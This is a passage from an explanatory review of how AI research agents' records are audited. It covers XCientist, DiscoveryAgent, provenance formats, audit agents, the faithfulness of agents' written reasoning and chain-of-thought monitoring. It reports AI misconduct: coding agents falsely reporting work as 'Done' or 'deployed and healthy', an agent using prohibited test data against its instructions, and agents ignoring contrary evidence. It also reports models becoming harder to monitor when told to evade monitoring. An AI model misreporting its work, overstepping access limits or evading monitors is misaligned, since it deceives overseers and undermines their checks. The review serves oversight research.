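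The last two columns come from a second, expanded review, in which Wang and colleagues gave all 198 unverifiable records to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with web access. For the three comparison systems, 113 of 172 records were supported, 34 had drifted and 25 stayed unresolved. For XCientist, 22 of 26 were supported, one had drifted and three stayed unresolved.

About two-thirds of the claims that had counted against the comparison systems were therefore fine. But a fifth were mismatches that couldn't be detected while the records were missing. Adding these to the first count brings confirmed drift to 1.1% for XCientist and between 8.1% and 18.9% for the others. These rates are better evidence of a difference in correctness than the headline rates, but they depend on one model's judgment, and the review didn't recheck the claims that the first audit had accepted.

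### What people found in twenty records

People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. They changed five labels from unverifiable to supported after finding run records or scores that the automated audit didn't have. They changed one from drifted to supported because they read a sentence about earlier studies less literally. The 70% agreement isn't an accuracy rate, since the reviewers had more evidence than the model and the records weren't a random sample.

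All six changes favored the comparison systems. Fifteen of the 20 records belonged to them, and the reviewers changed none of XCientist's five labels. With so few records, this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that the automated audit may have been too strict with the other systems, partly because it hadn't found all their files.

The label "drifted" also covers errors that differ widely in seriousness. In the traffic task, XCientist reported that one version reduced errors by 1.06–1.75% when sensors were missing, when the correct range was 1.05–1.76%. In the heat task, it claimed that one part of its model was essential because disabling it ruined the results. But the test had skipped that part's training and left its untrained output in the final answer, which would spoil almost any model. The AI Scientist v2 reported that a setting helped on one benchmark and hurt on two others,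 while the configuration files showed the reverse. The rate gives all three errors the same weight, although a reader would want to know about the last two much more than the first.

Another XCientist record shows a weakness of the evidence graph. A claim about an earlier paper could be traced only to a summary in the graph, because the record contained neither the paper's text nor its abstract. Both the model and the people judged the claim unverifiable. The summary shows where XCientist got its wording, but a language model wrote the summary, so it can't prove what the paper found. The quotation that the graph is supposed to store with each summary is therefore more useful to an auditor than the summary itself.

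EvoScientist's code often came without proof that it had produced the reported result. In one case, the files included matching copies of the source code but nothing that tied them to the runs. This problem is probably widespread. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 83% of the work it covered disclosed code but only 38% disclosed seeds and traces. (A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, and others need it to repeat a run exactly.) *Beyond the Text* (2026) distinguishes mismatches that an auditor can find by reading the code from those that appear only when somebody runs it, such as an exaggerated score. With a trustworthy record of the original run, the auditor may be able to find an exaggerated score without rerunning the code.

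### How fair the comparison was

XCientist's developers also designed the audit, which covers the three relations that XCientist's files are organized to preserve. XCientist's records already linked selected ideas to their experiment folders, while the other systems' files had to go through adapters. This advantage is partly fair, because leaving records in a usable form is part of being auditable. But an adapter that overlooks a file makes a system look less auditable than it is.

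The same difficulty affects other work in this area. *Scientist One Verifiable Autonomous Research via Chain of Evidence* audited 60 papers from four systems and found at least one failure in every baseline system, but this audit, too, came from the developers of a competing system.

The auditors also judged each system on its own claims, so a system can lower its rate of unverifiable claims by making more claims that are easy to check. XCientist had about three times as many records as any other system. Suppose a system makes ten claims and four are unverifiable, for a rate of 40%. If it adds 90 simple claims that can be confirmed from its files, the rate falls to 4%, although the original four are no easier to verify. The auditors limited this effect by merging repeated claims and leaving out isolated table entries, but they couldn't remove it.

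Some of the rates also rest on very few claims. InternAgent-1.5's 66.7% for literature claims in the heat task is two claims out of three. In the closest of the nine comparisons, The AI Scientist v2 had two problem claims among its 20 conclusions about memory, and XCientist had four among 69. With one fewer problem claim, The AI Scientist v2 would have had the lower rate.

Even if XCientist is more auditable, nobody knows which part of it is responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effects of the evidence graph, the component records or the contracts. The contracts may account for most of any improvement, or XCientist may be easier to audit just because it saves more files. They could test this with the method XCientist applies to its own ideas: switch off one module at a time, repeat each project several times, and give every version's records to the same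 auditors, ideally independent ones.

### Two formats for other systems

XCientist's records are specific to that system, but two other groups have proposed formats that any research system could use. Rasheed and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, and Yin, Du and colleagues followed in August with *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Both groups begin by objecting that an ordinary event log records which calls a system made and when, but has no entry for a scientific claim.

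Rasheed and colleagues propose a provenance graph with three kinds of node. Source nodes contain an excerpt, its address and the time of retrieval. Reasoning nodes record an inference, its type and the model that made it. Claim nodes contain a statement and its place in the report. Typed links show whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each support link has a strength between 0 and 1. To check a claim, a reviewer starts at its node and follows the links backward.

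The link types matter because search tools find papers by similarity of subject. If one paper finds rainfall useful for predicting bicycle hire and another finds it useless, a search will return both because their subject and wording are similar, but it won't indicate that they disagree. A log would then list two retrieved papers, while the graph would connect them with a "contradicts" link, and a reviewer could ask for every link of that type.

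Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a report that makes three claims from four sources. Without a graph, the report scores 0.33 for provenance coverage, 0.25 for provenance soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. With the graph, it scores 1 on all three. A real graph would contain some mistakes, because software has to judge whether each source supports the claim.

They also suggest estimating the effort of an audit automatically, by counting the steps and sources on a claim's path. This seems doubtful. One of Kosmos's inferences went from a one-point change in fat content to an explanation of how a brain adapts to cold, and checking that single step may take longer than checking ten steps of arithmetic.

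Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory build their format around artifacts, such as plans, scripts, tables, chemical samples and drafts. Each artifact and each important claim gets a permanent identifier. Other records show which artifacts produced which others, who or what evaluated an artifact and with what verdict, which candidates the system kept or dropped, and when a person intervened. Nothing is overwritten, so a corrected claim appears alongside the old one.

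One example concerns an invented number. The record shows that the system tied claim 23 from the fourth draft to the table of scores from run 7. A checking program found 84.7 in that table where the claim had 87.4, and recorded a failure along with its own version number. A reviewer could find this failure by searching for all claims that failed a check, without reading the hundreds of model calls around it in the log.

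For the bicycle study, the provenance graph is the better place to look for the discarded paper that found no benefit from rainfall data. However, its source nodes are meant for evidence retrieved from outside, so the system's own experiments don't fit easily. The artifact records would show six versions of the model and the decision to keep one, which the graph has no standard way to express. They would also show which table the script used, if each table had its own identifier. If the system had registered the whole data folder as one artifact, the wrong rainfall table would look the same as the right one. Yin and colleagues consider what level of detail to register artifacts at the hardest open question, and expect each field to need its own conventions.

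The format also handles confidential data better than an ordinary log. When a laboratory removes such data, the record still shows that it existed, who may see it and why it is hidden, so a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence. This would help with medical and commercial logs that authors can't publish in full.

Yin and colleagues accept that a perfect record can describe a bad test, and they haven't yet tried the format on reviewers. They suggest giving machine-written papers to two groups of people, one with the new records and one without, and measuring how quickly they find unsupported claims and how often they agree on the causes. The group without the new records should get the best ordinary records available, so that the new format isn't compared with a weak alternative. XCientist's retained files would suit a first trial, since the audit has already labelled several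 hundred of its claims.

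## DiscoveryAgent: checking research records with the help of other agents

Queen and colleagues ran a small trial much like the one Yin and colleagues proposed, and reported it in their November 2026 paper on DiscoveryAgent, a research system built mainly at Stanford University. Their reviewers could question an audit agent instead of reading the records themselves. An audit agent is an AI agent that searches another system's research records and reports errors or answers questions about them.

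### Rounds, queries and checkpoints

DiscoveryAgent takes a dataset and a research question and works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis:

1. A director agent receives the hypothesis and a summary of earlier findings. It sends one query at a time to a coding agent, a search agent or an agent for a particular data source, and gets back a short report.
2. At set intervals, a reviewing agent criticises the work so far, and the director takes the criticism into account in its next query.
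3. The round ends when the director judges that it has tested the hypothesis enough, or when it reaches its limit, usually 10 or 25 queries.
4. Other agents merge the round's report into the running summary, and the director starts the next round with an empty conversation.

After every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the settings. Version-control software saves the code, data and figures separately, and labels each saved state with its round and query. A reviewer who doubts a number from the sixth query of round four can open the conversation and code saved at that point and compare them with earlier ones. The tree of checkpoints also covers queries that led nowhere, whereas the links in a Kosmos report lead only to evidence that supports its statements.

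Audit agents work on these records from outside the research. One version can read and search the files but has no tools for editing them. The other can also run code, in a separate folder, to reproduce a result or extend an analysis. (The read-only version can still issue shell commands, which can normally change files, so its safety depends partly on the restrictions around it.)

### Choosing the next hypothesis

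DiscoveryAgent can choose its own hypotheses, or stop after each round and offer a scientist several candidates, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write a new one. Before deciding, they can ask the audit agent why the system ran an analysis or what evidence supports a finding. Staff at the transport office could have used a pause like this to object to treating weekdays and holidays alike.

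It is hard to say how much this steering improves the research. On the protein task, Queen and colleagues compared an autonomous run with one that a machine-learning scientist steered. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.531 without steering and 0.551 with it, and the steered run did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. But there was only one run of each kind, and the steered run used a stronger coding model for most of its rounds.

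An economist using DiscoveryAgent to study home insurance in Florida had to keep steering it back to description because it tried to infer causes. An astronomer who also used it found stepping in between rounds less tiring than approving every step. But when people step in only between rounds, a mistake in the first query of a round can affect up to 24 more before anyone looks.

### Fifty claims, half of them altered

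Queen and colleagues first tested whether an auditor could find errors without human help. They took 50 claims from each of three reports on the variable-star task, one by DiscoveryAgent, one by Kosmos and one by a coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. They then altered 25 of the 50 claims to make the research look better, and did this five times for each report, choosing different claims each time. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation that never took place.

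Claude models made the alterations, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for them. It had the same tools and settings for all three systems. It labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. If h is the number of altered claims it caught, f the number of false alarms and m the number of misses, then

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m).

With DiscoveryAgent's trace, the average F1 score was 0.965. An auditor that caught 24 altered claims, missed one and raised one false alarm would score 0.96. With DiscoveryAgent's report alone, the average fell to 0.268, about the score for catching four, missing 21 and raising one false alarm. Labelling all 50 claims as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so without the records GPT-5.6 Sol probably left most of the altered claims unflagged, which is sensible given that it couldn't check the report.

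Scores from the report alone were also poor for Kosmos (0.135) and the coding agent (0.315). Their traces helped the auditor too, but it still did worse with them than with DiscoveryAgent's traces, and the gap widened when two weaker models did the auditing.

The comparison between DiscoveryAgent's report and its trace is strong evidence that the records matter, since nothing else changed. The comparison between systems is weaker evidence, because the claims differed as well as the records. Queen and colleagues had other language models rate the difficulty of the alterations without telling them which system each came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after adjusting for difficulty. But, as with XCientist, the developers of one of the competing systems designed and ran the test.

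The other records were harder to use because some correct figures were missing from the main summary or table of results, and auditors often missed errors in those figures. In one Kosmos claim, the altered report gave the coverage of one color band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the obvious summary of the data pointed to another file for the figure. Another alteration changed the reported rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine audits caught this error; the correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main table of results.

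The coding agent had originally warned in its report that it used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. None of the three audits of the version without this warning detected the omission. The evidence was still in the records, but it was spread over several experiments rather than collected in one file. In another case, summaries of different versions of the model were mixed together, so a wrong score could look like the right score for another version. A short index listing the final value of each result and the file it came from might have helped with these errors, but saving more files would not have helped with any of them.

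In this experiment, the records always contained the right answer, because Queen and colleagues altered only the claims. Suppose the coding agent in the bicycle study had named its column of measured rain "forecast", and every later summary had repeated the name. An auditor who compared the paper with the summaries would find that they agreed. It would have to trace the column to its source to discover the mistake.

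### Eight reviewers and one hour

For the human study, Queen and colleagues had AI write a paper about an unfinished run on the protein task. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert. The team removed duplicates, easy errors and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, which left 36. Eight participants, randomly split into two groups of four, then had an hour to review the same faulty paper.

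| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints | No | Yes |
| AI tools | None allowed | Audit agent |
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

The paper's abstract states that scientists with audit agents identified "14x more valid errors", which is the ratio of inserted errors found per person (3.50 / 0.25 = 14). The introduction gives a factor of nine, which is the ratio between the shares of findings that matched an inserted error (42.4% / 4.8% ≈ 8.9).

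Both ratios depend on a single success in the code group. If that group had found one more error, the first ratio would have been seven, and if it had found none, the ratio would have been undefined. The difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. "Valid errors" is also misleading, because the study counted only errors that the team had inserted. The other 19 findings in the audit group and 20 in the code group might be false alarms, or they might be real mistakes in an AI-written paper.

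The audit group still missed most of the errors, finding an average of 3.50 out of 36. That is less than 10%, far below the auditor's score in the first experiment. That auditor had to label each claim in a list of 50, whereas the participants had to decide what in the paper was worth asking about.

The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from the audit agent, because the audit group had the checkpoints as well. Some errors may have contradicted only the agents' logs, which the code group never had. The ban on AI tools also made the code group's task harder than usual, since many researchers would now ask a general coding agent to look for mistakes in the code. A better study would have four groups, with and without the checkpoints and with and without an AI agent. If people with an ordinary coding agent and the checkpoints did as well as the audit group, a journal would need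 good records more than special auditing software.

A person can catch an audit agent's mistakes, as happened in one participant's session. The agent reported an inconsistency in the paper's statistics, and the participant pointed to a figure that suggested there was none. The agent then found that it had compared two different quantities and withdrew the claim. Someone with less knowledge or less time might have reported the inconsistency as an error in the paper.

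### Restarting from round five

An audit agent also helped find a serious problem that nobody had planted. In the autonomous run on the protein task, DiscoveryAgent was using stored predictions of how mutations affect proteins. The audit agent traced these predictions to a download of the test data and identified the round when the download happened. The system's instructions prohibited this.

Queen and colleagues restarted the work at round six from the checkpoint saved at the end of round five. This kept the first five rounds and removed anything the system had since learned from the test data, because a checkpoint restores the running summary as well as the files. Like Meiklejohn with his reserved recordings, they had found that an instruction was not enough, so before restarting they blocked known sources of ProteinGym results and separated the system's files more strictly from the rest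 of the computer.

This is the best example so far of what detailed records make possible. With only a final report and a folder of code, the team might have had to discard the whole run, or might never have noticed the download. But restoring a checkpoint helps only if the work up to that point is sound. The team used audit agents again to confirm that the later rounds and the separate steered run had not accessed the test data, so confidence in the final result depends partly on the audit agents being right.

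### Natural errors

Audits of DiscoveryAgent's case studies found other natural errors. In a study of immune cells, the system needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as paralogs of one another. This undermined the conclusion of round three, but an audit found the error only after the run, even though a scientist had been choosing the hypotheses and could question an audit agent between rounds.

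The same study suggested that certain highly connected genes were especially promising drug targets. When the scientists repeated the analysis with audit agents, they adjusted for researchers knowing more about some genes than others. Most of the apparent advantage disappeared, and only the result for small-molecule drugs remained. The original report did not contradict the records, but the system had overlooked another explanation, and someone who knew the field had to raise it.

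These are individual cases, so they don't show how often auditors miss natural errors. The closest measurement comes from software development. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which coding agents told users what they had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This matters for DiscoveryAgent because its director receives only the coding agent's summary, not the full list of its actions.

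Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than the auditor in the DiscoveryAgent experiment, the reports and the records of the work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. A detector that used the same model with detailed guidance on common kinds of misreporting found 86.98%, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. The F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.89, compared with 0.965 for the altered claims about stars.

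The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but natural errors may be harder to find because they are often mixed with true statements, whereas an altered number contradicts a correct one somewhere in the records. For example, a coding agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy" after a health check passed, but the check had tested the old version. Another agent reported "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had sent them to the wrong copy of the project. Yang and colleagues classed the false "Done" as overstated success, by far the most common type of misreporting they found.

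### Checking the auditor

Independent evidence on AI auditors of AI-run research is still scarce. The most relevant comes from an audit by Luo and colleagues, who didn't build the systems they examined. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), the 2026 version of their work reports an accuracy of 53.7% from manuscripts alone and 81.5% with the records. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by the developers of another research system, also says that reviewers who have only the text can't detect invented experiments, and recommends reviewing agents with access to code and data. Several larger tests that use papers from ordinary research help show where AI reviewers fail.

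In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request to review an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised the detection rate of Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, from 28.8% to 61.0% on the astrophysics papers, partly because it began to write and run its own checks. Readers therefore learn little from being told that an AI agent audited a paper unless they also know which model it used and what its instructions were.

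Even with those instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 46.7%. An audit agent with access to every checkpoint may likewise read only a few. Its report should list the files it opened, so that a person can tell which claims it checked and which it accepted only because they sounded right.

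Using several auditors helps if they make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The missing warning in the coding agent's report was also an omission. This weakness is worrying because AI research systems often leave out things a reader needs to know, such as discarded papers and failed trials.

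Auditors that share blind spots add much less. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A common formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3 votes. It is better to add a different kind of check, such as rerunning the code, than a tenth similar judge.

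The auditor in the altered-claims experiment came from a different developer than the models that ran DiscoveryAgent and altered the claims. That was a good choice, but scientists won't always have the same protection. DiscoveryAgent's built-in audit agents and its coding agent both use Anthropic's agent software, so the researcher and the auditor may well be Claude models with similar gaps in their knowledge. Users can connect a different auditor, and should do so for important results.

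False alarms would also be more of a problem in practice, where errors are rarer than in these experiments. Half the claims in the altered-claims experiment were wrong, and half the projects in the test by Luo and colleagues were faulty. Some kinds of flag are also less reliable than others. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran the leading systems on papers without inserted errors, their panel judged 3% of flags about general issues to be false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

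A person can usually deal with a false alarm quickly if the auditor cites the file and line it relies on. Missed errors are harder because there is nothing to look up. No auditor will find them all, and neither do human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of inserted errors in controlled trials. But a reader can estimate how many errors an auditor has missed by hand-checking a random sample of the claims it passed. If all 30 claims in a sample are right, the reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the passed claims are wrong, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Whoever checks the sample should work from the original data where they can, because an incomplete record could mislead them in the same way as the auditor.

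## Hypothesis records and agent traces: does the written reasoning show how a result was reached?

An audit agent that compares a paper with its trace relies partly on what the research agents wrote about their own work. Suppose the planning agent in the bicycle study wrote that it chose rainfall because most of the twelve papers found a benefit. A reviewer could follow this explanation and confirm that most of the papers did find one. But the agent might have chosen rainfall regardless, because its model had learned in training that fewer people cycle in the rain. The explanation would then be readable but not faithful, since a faithful explanation reflects what determined the result.

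A reviewer can tell whether an explanation is clear by reading it, and can look up whether its statements are true. Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on what the agent would have done under different conditions. The trace records only the run that took place, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent would have dropped rainfall if the papers had found no benefit.

### What 626 traces contain

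In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly involved carrying out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required forming and testing hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra. The agents were built on three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and each model was run with two simple kinds of agent software.

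The analysis of reasoning covers 626 of these runs, all from the software that has the agent write out its reasoning between tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated them in two passes:

1. It read overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers. A commitment means that the agent has settled on an answer without enough evidence and won't revise it.
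2. It added links between the steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, or from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts.

Each label and link had to come with a quotation from the trace. Ríos-García and colleagues then counted how many traces contained certain patterns of steps and links:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
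| It collected evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| It made a claim and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed one from three. The agent wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

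The 68% is the share of traces that contain any unused evidence, so it doesn't measure how much evidence went unused. If an agent collects 20 results and has a 5% chance of overlooking each one, about 64% of its traces will contain at least one overlooked result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). This may explain why the pattern appeared in 81% of traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, but in only 35% of traces from GPT-OSS-120B. A hypothesis that the agent never revised may also have been right the first time, and a routine simulation may offer little to revise. The figures are more worrying for tasks that depend on hypotheses, where 60% of traces contained unused evidence and 63% contained an untested claim.

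Three experts reviewed the annotations in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. This is reassuring, though people who check existing labels may accept some that they would not have chosen themselves. A bigger limitation is that the annotating model was instructed not to guess at unwritten thoughts, so a result that an agent used without mentioning it would count as unused. The study therefore measures written reasoning, and some of the gaps may be steps that the agent took but did not write down.

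Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the models won't fix these faults. In their analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the agent software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple software designs, and neither required the agent to track its hypotheses.

### One hypothesis from proposal to verdict

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe software that does require this. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol keeps every hypothesis in a registry, with the evidence for and against it and the probability the agent currently gives it.

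They tried the protocol on three problems in materials science. One concerned double perovskites, crystals in which two kinds of metal atom share one set of positions. The metals can alternate in every direction, form layers or columns, or mix at random. The agent had to find out which arrangement a particular machine-learned model of atomic interactions favors for each compound, and why.

Hypothesis 4987 proposed that the arrangement depends on whether the two metals' electrons, and the distortions they cause in the crystal, are compatible. It passed through the registry as follows:

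1. The agent entered the hypothesis with a testable prediction, a probability of 0.50 that it was true, and a written reason for that number.
2. It ran calculations and attached the results as evidence. For each result, the agent had to certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. The registry stores uncertified results but doesn't let them change the probability.
3. The agent stated a new probability, with a reason, each time it attached certified evidence. The probability ended at 0.14.
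4. The agent marked the hypothesis as refuted. The registry allows this verdict only at 0.2 or below, and a verdict of "supported" only at 0.8 or above.

A refined version of the hypothesis was also refuted, falling from 0.58 to 0.18. The agent then turned to a different electronic explanation, which became part of its final rule. The registry never overwrites an entry, so a reader can recover this history without searching the full log.

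Takahara and Mizoguchi also gave one of the problems to an ordinary planning agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. It had the same language model, GPT-5.5, and the same tools for calculation. They ran each agent three times and worked out how often one kind of step led directly to another:

| Step and next step | Planning agent | Agent with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, then test | 1.00 | 0.85 |
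| Test, then evidence | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Evidence, then change in belief | 0 | 0.78 |
| Change in belief, then judgment | None to count | 0.40 |

The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This difference comes partly from how the analysis counts updates: it records one when an agent changes a probability with the protocol's tool, which the planning agent didn't have. The planning agent's figure of 1.00 is also based on at most three hypotheses per run. The comparison shows that the protocol leaves a fuller record, but not that the agent reached better conclusions.

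### Do the recorded beliefs guide the agent?

The agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so it could decide on a verdict first and then write down a number that permits that verdict. The registry would look the same in either case.

Some of the results make this worry reasonable. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, so at least some of them met the threshold for support before the agent had tested them in merged form.

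A reviewer can check whether the numbers are plausible. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

For hypothesis 4987, the odds fell from 1 (0.50 / 0.50) to about 0.16 (0.14 / 0.86). That drop is justified only if the evidence was about six times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. A materials scientist could judge from the calculations whether the evidence was that strong.

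Even a plausible number may have had no influence on what the agent did next. One could test this by restoring the run just before the verdict and changing 0.14 to 0.60, with the evidence left as it was. If the agent then kept testing the hypothesis instead of dropping it, the number had influenced its decision. Otherwise, the decision had depended on something else. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having software or an independent agent check the evidence, which would catch bad certificates but would not show whether the number affected the decision.

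Their agent also tested its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined. Successful predictions support a rule regardless of what the probabilities meant.

### Editing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the data an agent received and looked at whether its answer changed too. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with data files from a published study. One question asked which of four genes had been the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer was PECAM1, and the data supported it. Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the files:

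- In the harmless version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the labels, so the data still supported PECAM1.
- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1, so the data could no longer settle the question.
- In the reversed version, they swapped the values for PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so the data now supported PAX7.

They made similar edits for the other questions and recalculated a chosen statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. Then they ran the same agents from scratch on every version. The results for agents using three Claude models were:

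| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | 95% accuracy |
| None, only the question and background | 83% accuracy |
| Harmless edit | Same answer in 98% of runs, as when the agents repeated the original task |
| Evidence withdrawn | 35% of runs stated that the data could not decide, and 84% of those still gave the original answer |
| Evidence reversed | 61% of runs switched to the newly supported answer, and 30% kept the old one |

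Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if the agent got it right on the original data, changed it or flagged the problem when they withdrew the evidence, and switched it when they reversed the evidence. Only 41% of the Claude agents' runs met this standard. Accuracy was a poor guide to grounding. Claude Sonnet 5 had 100% accuracy but only 31% of its answers were grounded, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 87% accuracy and 56% grounded answers.

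When PECAM1 was missing from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported this and chose the gene anyway as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, where the agent notes the change in its written analysis but doesn't adjust its answer. The agent with the isopropyl ester did much the same. Such a trace is good evidence that the agent looked at the data, but it doesn't show that the data determined the answer.

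Zhang and Li also prove that reading a single trace cannot settle this. Two agents could produce identical traces on the original data, in which both load the file, compare the four genes, find that PECAM1 fits best and choose it. If the values for PECAM1 and PAX7 were swapped, one agent might switch to PAX7 while the other still answered PECAM1. A single run on the swapped data would distinguish them.

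Language models that judged the traces did badly for a related reason. They had the original answer as a reference and were not told about the edits. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons where the evidence had been reversed, they scored the run that ignored it above the run that followed it. Telling the judges to grade whether the analysis supported the answer largely corrected this.

The agents' prior knowledge seems to explain much of the problem. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents were therefore able to analyse the data, but when they recognised the gene names, they sometimes relied on what they already knew instead.

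The test is harsh in some ways. PECAM1 was the marker in the published study, so answering from memory is not a mistake in the usual sense, and elimination is sensible when an agent has to choose. When the agents could answer that the data were insufficient, they did so in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict established biology, although most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The 41% comes from 18 questions about known results and shouldn't be generalized to all research. But research aims to find things nobody knows yet, and an agent that would have reached the same conclusion from different data has learned nothing from the data it was given.

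A similar test would have exposed the error in the bicycle study, even if nobody at the transport office understood the code. The office could have replaced the rainfall forecasts with random numbers, left everything else alone and rerun the script. If the improvement had come from the forecasts, it should have disappeared. Instead the result would have been exactly 9% again, because the script never read the forecasts.

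### Chain of thought in 2026

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in text, before they answer or act. It can contain doubts and rejected ideas that never reach an agent's report, so it is a natural place for an auditor to look. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for using it to monitor a model:

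1. The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex problems.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text is faithful to the model's actual computation.
4. The monitor detects harmful behavior when it occurs.
5. The monitor does better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Recent models have made some of these conditions less secure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

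Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible. They say Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. None of the three companies publishes all five measurements that Davies and Bearman recommend. The measurements they do publish come mostly from private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

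Media reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

A monitor can also miss errors when it has the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three models look for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three other language models then judged each analysis. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but it labelled only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect.

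One analysis wrongly claimed that a program would miscalculate the length of a text containing null characters and write past the end of its memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so this could not happen. The jury accepted the claim, but a human expert rejected it. More faithful reasoning would not have helped the jury, because the mistake was already visible in the written analysis.

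In the second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model received a hint attributed to an authority. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that the written reasoning helped.

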